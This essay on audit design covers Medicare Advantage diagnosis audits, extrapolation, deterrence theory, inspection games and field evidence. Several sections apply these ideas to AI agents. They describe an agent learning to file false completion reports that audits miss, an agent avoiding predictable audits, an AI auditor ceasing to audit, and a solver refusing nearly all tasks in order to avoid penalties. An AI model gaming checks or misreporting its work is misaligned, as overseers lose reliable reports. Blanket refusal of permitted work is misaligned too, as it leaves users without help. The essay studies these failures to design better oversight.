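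One option was to sample only members with diagnoses that earlier audits had often found to be wrong. This is sound if CMS applies the resulting error rate only to members with those diagnoses. Applying it to the whole contract would repeat the mistake of using the error rate for long tasks to estimate false reports about short ones. An insurer that cannot see the method in advance has reason to worry about this, even if CMS does not intend to do it.

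Under the 2012 method, CMS would have charged the lower end of a 99 percent confidence interval, whereas HHS OIG uses a 90 percent interval. In the earlier example, with 16 false reports in a sample of 400, moving from 90 to 99 percent would lower the charge from 1,194 reports to about 738. When the auditor charges the lower limit, an imprecise estimate usually costs the government money, not the insurer. The objection is much stronger if CMS charges the central estimate from a small sample, because about half of all insurers would then pay more than they owed.

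Some insurers have denied that CMS may extrapolate at all. Avalere reports complaints that the agency had offered no legal rationale for it. According to the National Law Review, CMS later cited statutes, regulations, its own past practice and court decisions that accepted statistically valid sampling to estimate improper Medicare payments. The court decisions are the best support, although they concern providers' bills rather than insurers' diagnosis codes.

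### Payment rates built on unaudited codes

Suppose CMS wants to set the payment for a disease and finds 100 fee-for-service patients whose records carry the code for it. Ninety have the disease, and each costs $10,000 more than a healthy person. The other 10 have the code by mistake and cost nothing extra. The extra cost is $900,000 for 100 codes, so CMS sets the payment at $9,000 per code.

A private plan also has 100 members with the code, and its doctors make mistakes at the same rate. It receives 100 × $9,000, or $900,000, which is exactly what care for its 90 ill members costs. Then an audit finds the 10 wrong codes, and CMS takes back $90,000. The plan now has $810,000 to cover $900,000 of care, although its records were as accurate as the ones CMS used to set the rate.

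Plans with fewer errors end up with larger shortfalls, as the next table shows for three plans with 100 codes each.

| Wrong codes | Extra cost of ill members | Paid before the audit | Recovered in full | Shortfall after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $900,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| 10 | $900,000 | $900,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| 20 | $800,000 | $900,000 | $180,000 | $80,000 |

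After full recovery, every plan receives $9,000 for each member who costs $10,000. The plan with 20 wrong codes was overpaid by $100,000 before the audit, but CMS recovers $180,000. An adjuster of $80,000 would correct this. In general, let *C* be the true extra cost of an ill patient, *n* the number of codes the plan submits, *b* the error rate in the fee-for-service data and *e* the plan's own error rate. Then:

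Overpayment before the audit = *nC*(*e* − *b*)

Full recovery = *neC*(1 − *b*)

Adjuster = full recovery − overpayment = *nCb*(1 − *e*)

With *n* = 100, *C* = $10,000, *b* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.1, the adjuster is $90,000, which cancels the whole recovery.

But the adjuster does not help the plan with no wrong codes, which is $100,000 short before the audit begins and has no recovery to reduce. A better remedy is to raise the payment to $10,000 per code and recover the full payment for every wrong code. The three plans then receive $1,000,000, $900,000 and $800,000, which is what their ill members cost. So the arithmetic supports the insurers' claim that full recovery at the old rate underpays them, but it suggests that CMS should correct the rate rather than reduce the recovery.

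The size of the problem depends on what is wrong with the fee-for-service codes. The example assumes that the 10 patients were healthy. If they were all ill and their doctors had written careless notes, the 100 patients would have cost $1,000,000 and the rate would already be $10,000. A RADV-style review of fee-for-service charts would still mark those 10 codes as unsupported. So a high rate of unsupported codes in fee-for-service Medicare does not by itself prove that the payment rates are too low.

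Missing codes can push payments the other way. Suppose CMS also has data on 1,000 patients without the code, and 50 of them have the disease anyway and cost $10,000 extra each. That adds $500 to the average cost of a patient without the code. A patient with the code still costs $9,000 extra on average, so the code now adds $8,500 to the payment, and the other $500 goes into the base payment for everyone.

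Now suppose a private plan has 1,100 members just like these, and it records all 140 true cases and no false ones. It receives $500 for every member and $8,500 for every code:

1,100 × $500 + 140 × $8,500 = $1,740,000

The plan's ill members cost $1,400,000, so CMS overpays the plan by $340,000 even though an audit would find nothing wrong. Errors in fee-for-service data can therefore hurt or help a plan, depending on how thoroughly it codes. MedPAC's estimates of coding intensity suggest that private plans on average gain from the difference, even after the uniform discount. But some careful insurers already lose money under the discount, and some of them may also have a fair complaint about full recovery.

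### The government's replies

CMS's main answer is that an insurer was never entitled to payment for a diagnosis that the medical record doesn't support. On this view, an audit enforces the documentation requirement, and if payment rates are too low, CMS should raise them for every insurer through the yearly process that sets them. Shumate and colleagues add that MedPAC, which has no stake in the recoveries, told CMS that an adjuster would be the wrong remedy even if the rates were biased.

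The agency also argued that an adjuster would be unfair because it would correct payments only for audited plans. This argument was good when CMS audited about 60 plans a year, but it is weaker now that CMS audits almost 500 contracts. An adjuster would still be unfair to accurate plans, though, because it would help only insurers with something to repay.

The government's remaining legal argument is that Congress thinks Medicare Advantage payments are too high. CMS introduced the uniform discount in 2010, at 3.41 percent, and Congress later set a minimum by law, which has been 5.9 percent since 2019. CMS reasoned that Congress was unlikely to require this discount while also forbidding the agency to recover unsupported payments in full.

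This reply is less decisive than it looks, because the discount corrects for differences in coding, and some of those differences come from unsupported codes. If such codes alone make an insurer's risk scores 5.9 percent too high, the discount has already removed about that much from its payments, and full recovery would charge it for the same codes again. An insurer whose extra codes are all genuine also has its payments reduced by the discount, but it owes nothing in an audit. Nobody knows how common either case is.

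### The 2018 study

CMS had promised in 2012 to use data to determine the size of the adjuster. Its study concluded that errors in fee-for-service claims "do not have any systematic effect" on risk scores or on payments to insurers. According to Avalere, critics of the calculation complained that CMS had made an adjustment after the fact that removed differences supporting an adjuster. Some critics submitted their own studies.

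Whether a study finds an effect depends on which payments it compares. In the example with 100 patients, paying for unaudited codes at the unaudited rate gives 100 × $9,000, or $900,000. Paying for audited codes at a corrected rate gives 90 × $10,000, which is also $900,000, so a study that compared only these two would find no effect. The insurers complain that CMS pays for audited codes at the unaudited rate, which gives 90 × $9,000, or $810,000. Any step that rescales the results to keep average payments the same would hide this $90,000 gap.

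CMS released the underlying data in stages and extended the comment period several times. It had not preserved all the data from the original study, so it also released a replication. In the 2023 rule, CMS still rejected the critics' analyses but said its decision no longer depended on the study, since insurers would have to document their diagnoses even if the rates were biased. CMS may have thought this argument safer than relying on contested statistics. The court vacated the rule because of the change of argument, and the size of the bias remains in dispute.

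### The UnitedHealthcare ruling

The benchmark objection has already failed in a related case. A separate regulation, the Overpayment Rule, requires an insurer that learns a diagnosis lacks support to refund the payment within 60 days. UnitedHealthcare argued that this violated actuarial equivalence unless CMS also applied an adjuster. A trial judge agreed in 2018. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed that decision in 2021, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

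The D.C. Circuit held that actuarial equivalence governs how CMS designs the payment formula as a whole. It does not guarantee any insurer a precise amount or apply to the separate duty to return overpayments. The judges also saw no evidence that errors in traditional Medicare data had skewed the rates, and called the idea "implausible". UnitedHealthcare had never challenged the values that CMS assigned to particular diagnoses, and in the court's view it could not use the Overpayment Rule to raise that complaint late.

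The ruling did not address RADV, but CMS argues that the same reasoning applies because both rules take back money after CMS has made its risk-adjusted payments. The legal parallel is close, but the rules differ in practice. An insurer that knows a particular code is false has little claim to keep the payment for it. In an extrapolated audit, CMS charges the insurer for an error rate across the contract, and the insurer can ask how that rate compares with the error rate in the data used to set the payments. The Fifth Circuit also does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit.

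### Extrapolation in ordinary Medicare

Medicare has extrapolated from samples of doctors' and hospitals' bills for decades, but since 2003 the law has limited when its contractors may do so. The health secretary must first determine that the provider has "a sustained or high level of payment error", or that documented attempts to educate the provider have failed to correct the errors. CMS's manual for contractors gives an error rate of at least 50 percent in an earlier review as an example of a high level. A provider cannot appeal the finding that its error level was high, but it can dispute the findings on individual claims in the sample and the way the contractor drew the sample.

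In 2023 CMS set no such threshold for Medicare Advantage, so even a contract with a 5 percent error rate could face an extrapolated charge. There are reasons to treat insurers more strictly, since they have large compliance departments and often look for the codes themselves, while an extrapolated bill can close a small clinic. But the threshold protects ordinary providers from something like the benchmark problem. A provider whose claims are wrong half the time is almost certainly doing worse than average, while one with a 10 percent error rate may be making the same mistakes as everyone else.

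The threshold is a crude substitute for an adjuster, because a small difference in error rates near it can greatly change what a clinic owes. Suppose two clinics each have $1 million of similar claims, and a contractor checks $20,000 worth at each and extrapolates only if the error rate is at least 50 percent. A clinic with a 49 percent error rate repays $9,800, while one with a 51 percent error rate may owe $510,000, before any allowance for sampling error. A deduction that reflected the average error rate would avoid this jump.

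Providers who challenge extrapolation itself have generally lost in the federal appeals courts. Shumate and colleagues cite decisions from four of these courts that accepted sampling, including a 2020 Fifth Circuit ruling against Dominion Ambulance. As advocates for the government, they chose cases it won. Still, it is well established that a valid sample creates a presumption that the estimated overpayment is correct, and that the provider has to show what is wrong with the estimate.

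Challenges to particular audits do better, partly because contractors have judged them inconsistently. In a 2020 review of Medicare's appeals process, HHS OIG found that only some of the contractors who hear appeals ran a certain simulation test on the sampling, so the result of an appeal could depend on which contractor heard it. The test was associated with at least $42 million in extrapolated overpayments that contractors overturned in fiscal years 2017 and 2018. Either those overpayments should have stood, or other contractors had upheld some that would have failed the test.

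A provider can also win a large reduction without challenging the statistical method. If an appeal reverses 4 of the 16 false findings in the earlier sample of 400, the central estimate falls by a quarter, from 2,000 to 1,500. The lower limit, which determines the charge, falls by about a third, from 1,194 to about 798.

### When an AI's target comes from unaudited work

AI developers can recreate the benchmark problem without noticing. Suppose a company expects its coding agent to complete 100 jobs a week because its human contractors used to report that many. Nobody checked the contractors' reports, and 10 of every 100 jobs were unfinished. The agent also reports 100 jobs a week and finishes 90, but the company audits its reports and counts only the finished jobs. The agent now appears to fall 10 jobs short, although the contractors also finished only 90.

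If the company trains the agent to reach 100 audited jobs, an agent that works as well as the contractors will keep failing. It can reach the target by doing better work, as the company wants, or by learning to leave jobs unfinished in ways the audit misses. The second may be easier to learn if the audit consistently misses the same kinds of unfinished work. Penalizing every error can punish average honest work whenever the target comes from data that contain the same errors.

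The company could forgive the first 10 false reports each week, which would work like a fee-for-service adjuster. That would restore the comparison with the contractors, but it would also let the agent file 10 false reports a week without penalty. The company would do better to audit a random sample of the contractors' old jobs with the same check and lower the target to 90. It could then penalize every false report without demanding more finished work from the agent than the contractors delivered.

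## Setting the audit rate and the penalty

An auditor with a reliable check and a fair target still has to decide how often to audit and how heavily to penalize a false record. These choices determine whether an AI gains by gaming its records.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treats breaking the law like any other economic choice. People do it if they expect to gain more than they could by spending the same time and money on something else. For someone who cares only about the average result, filing a false report stops paying when:

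*q* × *F* > *g*

Here *g* is the gain from one false report, *q* is the chance that an audit catches it, and *F* is everything the person loses if that happens, including the original gain.

### Extrapolation as a penalty

Suppose an outside contractor runs the agents in the earlier example, and the company pays it $200 for each of the 50,000 reports. As before, 2,000 reports are false, so the contractor gains $400,000 it hasn't earned. The company audits 400 reports and finds 16 false ones.

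If the company takes back only the payments for those 16, the contractor returns $3,200, or 0.8 percent of its gain. To make faking unprofitable, the company would have to charge more than $25,000, or 125 times the $200 payment, for each false report it finds.

Extrapolation is another way to apply the same multiplier. Charging for 2,000 false reports after finding 16 is the same as charging $25,000 for each one found. Polinsky, in *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe*, derives a similar rule for offenders who lie about their wealth to get a smaller fine. The best fine for the lie is the fine for the offence divided by the probability of an audit.

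But extrapolation at the central estimate recovers only the $400,000 on average, which leaves the contractor no worse off than if it had filed no false reports. If the company charges for the lower limit of 1,194 reports, it recovers about $239,000, or 60 percent, and the contractor keeps the rest.

This assumes the company is certain to audit the contractor. The next table shows what happens if the company has many similar contractors and audits one in ten.

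| What the company charges for | Share of gain recovered if it audits every contractor | Average share recovered if it audits one in ten | Multiplier needed to break even at one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports found | 0.8% | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| Lower limit | 60% | 6% | 17 |
| Central estimate | 100% | 10% | 10 |

Extrapolation alone can recover the money from the contractors that the company audits, but it deters faking only if the company adds a surcharge, or if it recovers the central estimate, an audit is nearly certain, and faking has some other consequence, such as losing the contract. Even the triple damages available under the False Claims Act may not deter faking, because three times the lower limit is only about 1.8 times the gain. Faking is still profitable unless the chance that the contractor is both audited and proved to have acted knowingly is above 56 percent.

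Charging the lower limit also makes a small amount of faking fairly safe. If the sample of 400 contains two or fewer false reports, the lower limit is below zero and the company can charge only for the ones it found. A contractor with 250 false reports, worth $50,000, would get a result like this about two thirds of the time.

By the same arithmetic, CMS's expansion from auditing about 60 plans a year to almost 500 contracts could strengthen deterrence more than using the central estimate instead of the lower limit would, provided that CMS extrapolates from its audit samples at all.

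### Fewer audits and heavier penalties

Audits cost money, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. At $50 each, 400 audits cost the company $20,000. It could instead audit 40 reports and charge $250,000 for each false one, which would save $18,000 and leave the expected penalty unchanged. Becker concludes that if offenders don't mind risk, society loses least when the chance of conviction is close to zero and the punishment is severe enough to make up for it.

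He also gives reasons to doubt that this would work. People with experience of the courts generally think offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, and the crime statistics he cites support this. In his model, this means offenders enjoy risk, so a rare, heavy penalty deters them less than a certain penalty equal to its average would. Judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh. An auditor might similarly hesitate to mark a doubtful report as false if that would cost someone $250,000.

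A heavy penalty also makes hiding more worthwhile. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* (2016) draws on earlier research in which firms spend more on avoiding detection as fines rise. The paper notes that a regulator that raises fines and cuts monitoring may therefore save nothing overall.

### When the auditor can change its mind

So far the company has followed a fixed plan, but an auditor who keeps finding nothing has a reason to audit less. Game theorists study this problem with the inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to inspect and the other party decides whether to break the rules, each without knowing the other's choice.

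Suppose an audit costs the company *c* = $50, and catching a false report is worth *b* = $500 to the company. A false report gains the contractor *g* = $200, but costs the contractor *F* = $1,000 if the company audits it. The company would not keep auditing every report, because the contractor would then never fake one and the audits would be a waste. Nor would it keep skipping audits, because the contractor would then always fake reports and audits would become worthwhile.

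The game has a stable solution on paper only if both sides choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent. This is called a mixed equilibrium. The contractor is indifferent when the expected loss from faking equals the gain, and the company is indifferent when the expected benefit of an audit equals its cost:

Audit rate = *g* / *F* = 200 / 1,000 = 20 percent

Share of false reports = *c* / *b* = 50 / 500 = 10 percent

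The penalty doesn't appear in the second formula. If the company doubles the penalty to $2,000, the audit rate falls to 10 percent, but the contractor still fakes 10 percent of its reports. The heavier penalty discourages faking at first, which makes audits less worthwhile, so the company does fewer of them until faking is profitable again.

*Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that this is awkward for policy because, in equilibrium, the crime rate depends on neither the size of the penalty nor the gain from crime. People seem to follow the theory only partly. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders also responded to the punishment more than it predicts.

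In the equilibrium, the company's own costs and benefits determine how much faking occurs. If it cuts the cost of an audit to $25, the share of false reports falls to 5 percent. If it keeps the penalty as income, *b* rises with *F*, and heavier penalties do reduce faking. For example, if catching a false report is worth exactly the penalty, the share is 5 percent with a $1,000 penalty and 2.5 percent with a $2,000 penalty. But an auditor who profits from each finding also has a reason to report faults that aren't there.

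### Committing to an audit rate

The odd result depends on the company being free to cut back on audits. Suppose it instead announces that it will audit 21 percent of reports whatever it finds, and the contractor believes it. Each false report now brings in $200 and costs $210 on average, so the contractor stops faking.

| Penalty | Audit rate without commitment | False reports without commitment | Audit rate with commitment | False reports with commitment |
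|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 20% | 10% | Just above 20% | None |
| $2,000 | 10% | 10% | Just above 10% | None |

If the company commits to an audit rate, it can raise the penalty and audit less without any increase in faking, as in Becker's analysis. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in their survey *Inspection games*, call this kind of commitment leadership. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, studies an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over time. The inspector follows the same random schedule with or without commitment, but commitment makes the other party obey the rules for as long as inspections remain, when they would otherwise sometimes break them.

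Such a promise is hard to keep. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, explains that once a party has reported truthfully, the auditor no longer benefits from a costly audit. It is also hard to tell whether an auditor is following a random policy, because a skipped audit looks the same whether chance or laziness caused it. The public draw described earlier lets outsiders check which reports the company should have audited, but not how carefully it audited them.

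Another solution is to delegate the audits. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a government that cannot commit to a tax audit policy can do as well as one that can, if it delegates audits to a manager whose pay depends on totals that the public can see. The company in the example could pay an audit team for completing the announced number of audits, so that the team has no reason to stop when it finds nothing.

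A company that commits to an audit rate in advance gives up some flexibility to respond when circumstances change. *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games*, by Leshem and Tabbach, considers cases where enforcement can repair the harm from a violation. In these cases, an enforcer who waits can match its effort to the number of violations that have occurred. If false reports leave a company with broken software in use, it may reasonably keep some audits in reserve so that it can respond in this way.

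Random audits are not always necessary either. In *Relational enforcement*, Achim and Knoepfle (2024) study a long relationship in which the inspector has not committed to random inspections. The inspector does best with predictable inspections, which stop while the other party admits to a breach and pays a fine. But in their model, compliance tends to persist from one moment to the next, as it might in a factory with safety equipment. An AI agent can fake one report and write an honest one a minute later, so it would find predictable audits much easier to avoid.

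### The inspection game with two language models

Agarwal and colleagues apply the inspection game to a pair of language models in training. One model, the solver, answers a question, and the other, the auditor, decides whether to challenge the answer.

Their auditor also pays a cost, *w*, when it challenges an answer that turns out to be right. In the letters used above, the equilibrium is:

Audit rate = *g* / *F*

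Share of bad answers = (*c* + *w*) / (*b* + *w*)

The gain *g* is now the extra reward the solver gets from a persuasive wrong answer, and *F* is the difference in reward between an answer that passes an audit and one that fails. If *w* is zero, the second formula is the same as before. In the contractor example, a *w* of $50 would raise the share of false reports from 10 to 18 percent, because the auditor would have less reason to check.

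Models in training may keep circling this equilibrium without settling, because each adjusts gradually to the other. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. A controller chooses among eight sets of rewards, including one that heavily punishes missed bugs and one that encourages the solver to abstain when unsure. After each round, it measures how well the two models do on separate tasks and updates its estimate for the set it just used, giving recent results more weight. It usually picks sets with high estimates but sometimes tries ones whose value is still uncertain, a method called Thompson sampling.

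The controller judges the outcome by a separate scale, which reflects what a human overseer might want:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, no challenge | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer that the auditor catches | 0.5 |
| Solver abstains | 0.1 |
| Correct answer that the auditor wrongly challenges | −0.3 |
| Wrong answer that the auditor misses | −1.0 |

In the main experiment, the solver and auditor both started as copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model for programming. The solver wrote a Python program or abstained. The auditor then abstained or wrote a single test that a correct program should pass and a faulty one should fail. Training lasted 80 rounds, each with 75 GRPO steps for the solver and 75 for the auditor.

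Agarwal and colleagues count any submitted program that fails the benchmark's tests as a hallucination. The term usually has a narrower meaning, an invented fact. They report hallucinations as a share of all samples, so a solver can lower the rate just by abstaining.

With adaptive rewards, the hallucination rate on held-out tasks fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent. This was 52 percent lower than the best baseline, which used a fixed set of default rewards and ended at 59.8 percent. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems, the hallucination rate was 56.75 percent with adaptive rewards. This was 32 percent lower than the 84 percent rate of a baseline with fixed rewards for right and wrong answers.

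Almost all of the improvement came from abstaining. When the researchers prevented the trained solver from abstaining, 58 percent of its programs failed on the held-out tasks and 85 percent failed on LiveCodeBench, much like the baselines. The solver chose well when to abstain, since its forced answers to questions it would have skipped failed 86 percent of the time on the held-out tasks and 99 percent on LiveCodeBench. But it solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems overall than the baseline with right-or-wrong rewards. The researchers trained each version only once, so it's unclear how much the results would vary across runs.

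The run with fixed default rewards resembles the inspection game's odd result, because the auditor nearly stopped auditing, abstaining 99.7 percent of the time partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver's improvement, which left fewer errors to catch, but the final solver was still wrong on about 60 percent of held-out samples. A simpler explanation is that the auditor lost 2 points for an invalid test and nothing for abstaining on a faulty program.

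Another proposed safeguard is for tasks with no benchmark tests. A more reliable judge reviews every answer that the auditor challenges, plus a random share of the others. The judge chooses that random share only after the answer and the auditor's decision are final. If the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, the error can count against both the answering model and the auditor, so the auditor can no longer avoid all risk by abstaining.

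### Which reports to audit

Auditing every report at the same rate is often wasteful, because some are much more tempting to fake than others. Economists have worked out better schemes for taxes, loans and insurance.

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers a contract in which one party knows how well an investment did and the other has to pay to find out. If the contract must specify exactly when to check, the best one resembles an ordinary loan, in which the borrower makes a fixed payment and the lender investigates only when the borrower claims to be unable to pay. Townsend then shows that investigating a random share of those claims can be better. If every claim were investigated, a lying borrower would lose far more than the lie could gain, so the lender can investigate less often and still make lying unprofitable.

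Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, work out the audit rates for a tax collector who doesn't know how much each person owns. In their example, people have 1, 2 or 3 units of wealth, an audit costs 1 unit, and anyone who lies and gets audited loses everything. The scheme that raises the most money after audit costs is:

| Reported wealth | Share of people | Chance of an audit | Tax without an audit | Tax after an honest report and an audit | Average tax |
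|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/5 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 2.2 | No audits | 2.2 |

People with 3 units keep 0.8 units if they tell the truth. If they report 2, they have a 4 in 5 chance of keeping 1 unit and otherwise lose everything. If they report 1, they have a 2 in 5 chance of keeping 2 units. Both lies also average 0.8 units, so lying gains them nothing, and a slightly higher audit rate would make it worse than telling the truth.

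After paying for the audits, the collector raises 1.1 units per person. Without random audits, the most it can raise is 1.0, either by taking 1 unit from everyone and auditing no one or by auditing everyone who claims they can't afford a higher tax.

Honest people with 2 units get all their tax back if the collector audits them. Border and Sobel find that an audit never leaves an honest person worse off under an efficient scheme, even if that person dislikes risk. In *Tight Samurai Accountant*, Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025) narrow the set of efficient schemes further without excluding the best ones.

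The company could use a similar rebate to deter faking without a fine. Suppose it audits 10 percent of reports. If it pays a flat $200 and takes back the payment for any false report it finds, a contractor that fakes everything still averages $180 per report. If it pays $150 for an unaudited report and $650 for one that passes an audit, an honest contractor still averages $200, but one that fakes everything averages $135.

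Taxpayers gain by reporting too little, while insurers and coding agents usually gain by claiming too much. So the company should audit reports of finished work more often than reports of failure, and large claims more often than small ones. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) analyses a similar case, in which several people each want as much of a good as possible and the person dividing it can audit only a fixed number of them. The best scheme is to randomly audit people whose claims are above a cutoff.

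Rewards for honesty can also work without payments. In the setting of *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026), an inspector who can fully commit leaves the most efficient parties alone, excludes the least efficient, and checks those in between at random, rewarding them if their reports prove truthful. For an AI agent, the reward might be more freedom on later tasks.

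These schemes are designed to deter lying rather than measure it, so a direction test would still need some audits of reports that nobody has a reason to fake.

### Limits on what the auditor can take

Border and Sobel assume that people can't pay more than they own, which rules out rare but enormous fines. If the most a company can charge for a false report is $2,000, and the person who files it gains $200, the company has to catch at least one in ten false reports to deter them. With 50,000 reports, that means 5,000 audits.

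Extrapolation reduces the number of audits, but the penalty is still limited by what the contractor can pay. A contractor that owns $300,000 can pay for only 1,500 false reports at $200 each. Once it expects to owe that much, faking more reports won't increase what it pays. The company could ask for a deposit or hold back some payments until after the audit, but either would make it harder for small, honest contractors to take the work.

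### False accusations

In a later lecture, Becker added that the state should consider the likelihood of punishing innocent people. This risk matters more when each finding carries a large multiplier. Suppose the company's audit catches every false report but also fails 2 percent of true ones. In a sample of 400 with 16 false reports and 384 true ones, about 8 true reports fail. About a third of the 24 penalties fall on honest reports, and at $25,000 each, these 8 wrongful penalties cost the contractor about $200,000.

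The share of penalties that are mistaken rises as deterrence improves. If the contractor cuts its false reports by nine tenths, to 200, a typical sample will contain one or two false reports and still about 8 true ones that fail. More than four in five penalties will then be mistakes, and if the contractor stops faking reports completely, all of them will be.

False accusations also weaken deterrence, since honest reports now carry some risk of a penalty too. Let *a* be the audit rate, *t* the chance that an audit fails a false report, and *f* the chance that it fails a true one. Faking stops paying when:

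*a* × *F* × (*t* − *f*) > *g*

Agarwal and colleagues derive the same condition for a judge that makes mistakes, with an additional term for the solver's own random errors. In the example, the break-even penalty rises only slightly, from $25,000 to about $25,510. But if an audit fails true reports as often as false ones, *t* − *f* is zero and no penalty will deter faking. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) finds that even when inspections can raise false alarms, the other party will obey the rules under reasonable assumptions if the inspector announces the procedure in advance.

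Honest contractors bear most of the cost. A contractor that files 50,000 true reports should expect 8 wrong findings and a charge of $200,000, or 2 percent of its income. If its profit margin is below 2 percent, it will lose money.

A second review before the company charges anyone would reduce this problem, and the company would need to repeat only 24 of the 400 audits. If the second reviewer also failed 2 percent of true reports, but its mistakes were unrelated to the first reviewer's, the expected number of honest reports penalized would fall from about 8 to less than one.

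### When honest work stops paying

Contractors also make honest mistakes, and a severe penalty can discourage them from attempting difficult work. Suppose a job pays $200 and costs the contractor $150, for a profit of $50. With a 0.8 percent audit rate and a $25,000 penalty, each false report costs $200 on average. If the contractor unknowingly gets 4 percent of easy jobs wrong, it pays an average of $8 per job in penalties and still makes money. If it gets 30 percent of hard jobs wrong, the average penalty is $60 per job, which exceeds the profit, so it will turn them down. With double the penalty, even jobs with a 13 percent error rate lose money.

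Similarly, an insurer facing a very high penalty for unsupported diagnoses may stop submitting true diagnoses that have untidy documentation, and then be paid too little for patients who really are ill.

Letting the contractor report a job as unfinished without a penalty helps, but rewarding it for doing so can backfire. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a solver without an auditor, giving it 1 point for a correct program, 0 for a wrong one and 0.1 for abstaining. By the end, it abstained on 97.5 percent of held-out samples and on all 400 LiveCodeBench problems. Its hallucination rate on the held-out tasks was 1 percent, but that figure is misleading on its own because the solver solved only 1.5 percent of them. Before training, the model was wrong on about 62 percent of samples, so answering every question could have earned it up to 0.38 points on average, nearly four times as much as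 abstaining.

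## What audits have done to the behaviour of people and organizations

In theory, people game a record less when an audit becomes more likely or its consequences become worse. This is hard to test because auditors usually go where they expect to find problems, so the places with the most audits often have the most cheating. Several economists have avoided this problem by studying cases where a lottery or a geographic boundary decided who faced more audits.

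### Village roads in Indonesia

In 2003 a national programme in Indonesia paid villages to surface their dirt roads, and each project had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) studied 608 of these villages. Officials in a randomly chosen group learned before building began that auditors would certainly come.

Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug core samples from the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. Olken also built four short test roads to find out how much material normally disappears without theft. In villages that were not promised an audit, 27.7 percent of the reported spending on the road was missing, compared with 19.2 percent in villages that were. Other ways of making the comparison gave reductions of between 5 and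 9 percentage points, and the lowest of these estimates could be due to chance.

Almost a fifth of the money was still missing in villages that were certain of an audit, because an audit rarely led to a penalty. Auditors found at least one problem in 90 percent of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and would not have supported a prosecution. The audits seem to have worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6 percent of the spending was missing in those villages.

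The audits also changed who got the jobs. Relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road for pay, and relatives of village officials became 8 points more likely. The average for all households was 30 percent. The auditors checked the accounts and the road, but not the workers' family ties. Officials may have replaced theft with favours, or they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work. Olken leans towards the first explanation, partly because relatives of officials tended to get the better-paid jobs.

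The experiment compared only two audit rates, so it doesn't show whether auditing a quarter of the villages would have worked nearly as well. It also lasted only one project, and over several years officials might have learned to bribe the auditors.

### A lottery in Brazil and letters in Denmark

Since 2003, Brazil's federal comptroller has selected municipalities by public lottery and sent auditors to check how each one spent its federal money. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. The lottery had determined which municipalities were in each group, and both groups had the same odds of another audit. The previously audited municipalities had 7.9 percent fewer corrupt acts, but no fewer cases of simple mismanagement.

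An earlier audit seems to have changed what mayors believed about the risk, since it should have made little difference if they had already known the true odds. An audit raised the chance of a police crackdown or a conviction by 20 percent. News of audits also reached neighbouring municipalities. In those with a local AM radio station, corruption fell by 7.5 percent for each additional neighbour that had been audited. Neighbours' audits had no detectable effect where there was no local media.

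These figures count only the corruption that auditors found, so a mayor who had learned to hide it better would look more honest. Avis and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. Mayors did not switch between common kinds of fraud or move spending to other sectors. Switching would have been difficult because the comptroller also randomly selected many of the projects and sectors it examined.

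The study probably understates what the lottery achieved, because even municipalities being audited for the first time had known for years that they might be chosen. Avis and colleagues cite an experiment that tested the threat of an audit more directly. The comptroller told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them in a year's time, and waste or corruption in their purchasing fell by about 20 percent. They also cite a study of Puerto Rico, where audits published just before an election reduced corruption, but the effect faded by later rounds.

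*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2010) describes a similar experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. The letters led people to report more income, and the effect was larger when the letter stated a higher chance of an audit.

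Danish tax audits found little evasion on income that third parties, such as employers, also reported to the authority. People evaded tax on only 0.3 percent of that income, compared with 37 percent of the income they reported themselves. The auditors presumably missed some hidden income, so the true gap between the two rates may be wider. Third parties reported 95 percent of all income, which implies an overall evasion rate of about 2 percent. NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* attributes the country's low evasion more to this reporting than to any moral reluctance to cheat. Logs that an AI agent can't edit are similar to third-party reports, so a developer that has them can reserve most of its audits for what the agent reports about itself.

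### Recovery audits of hospital stays

The best evidence from health care concerns hospital stays in fee-for-service Medicare. Medicare pays hospitals a set price that rarely depends on the length of the stay, so stays of two days or less were very profitable. Officials suspected that many were unnecessary. In 2011 Medicare began letting private firms called recovery audit contractors take back the payments for such stays. Their software flagged suspicious claims, and a nurse or medical coder then read the records. At the programme's peak, the contractors audited 4 percent of all admissions.

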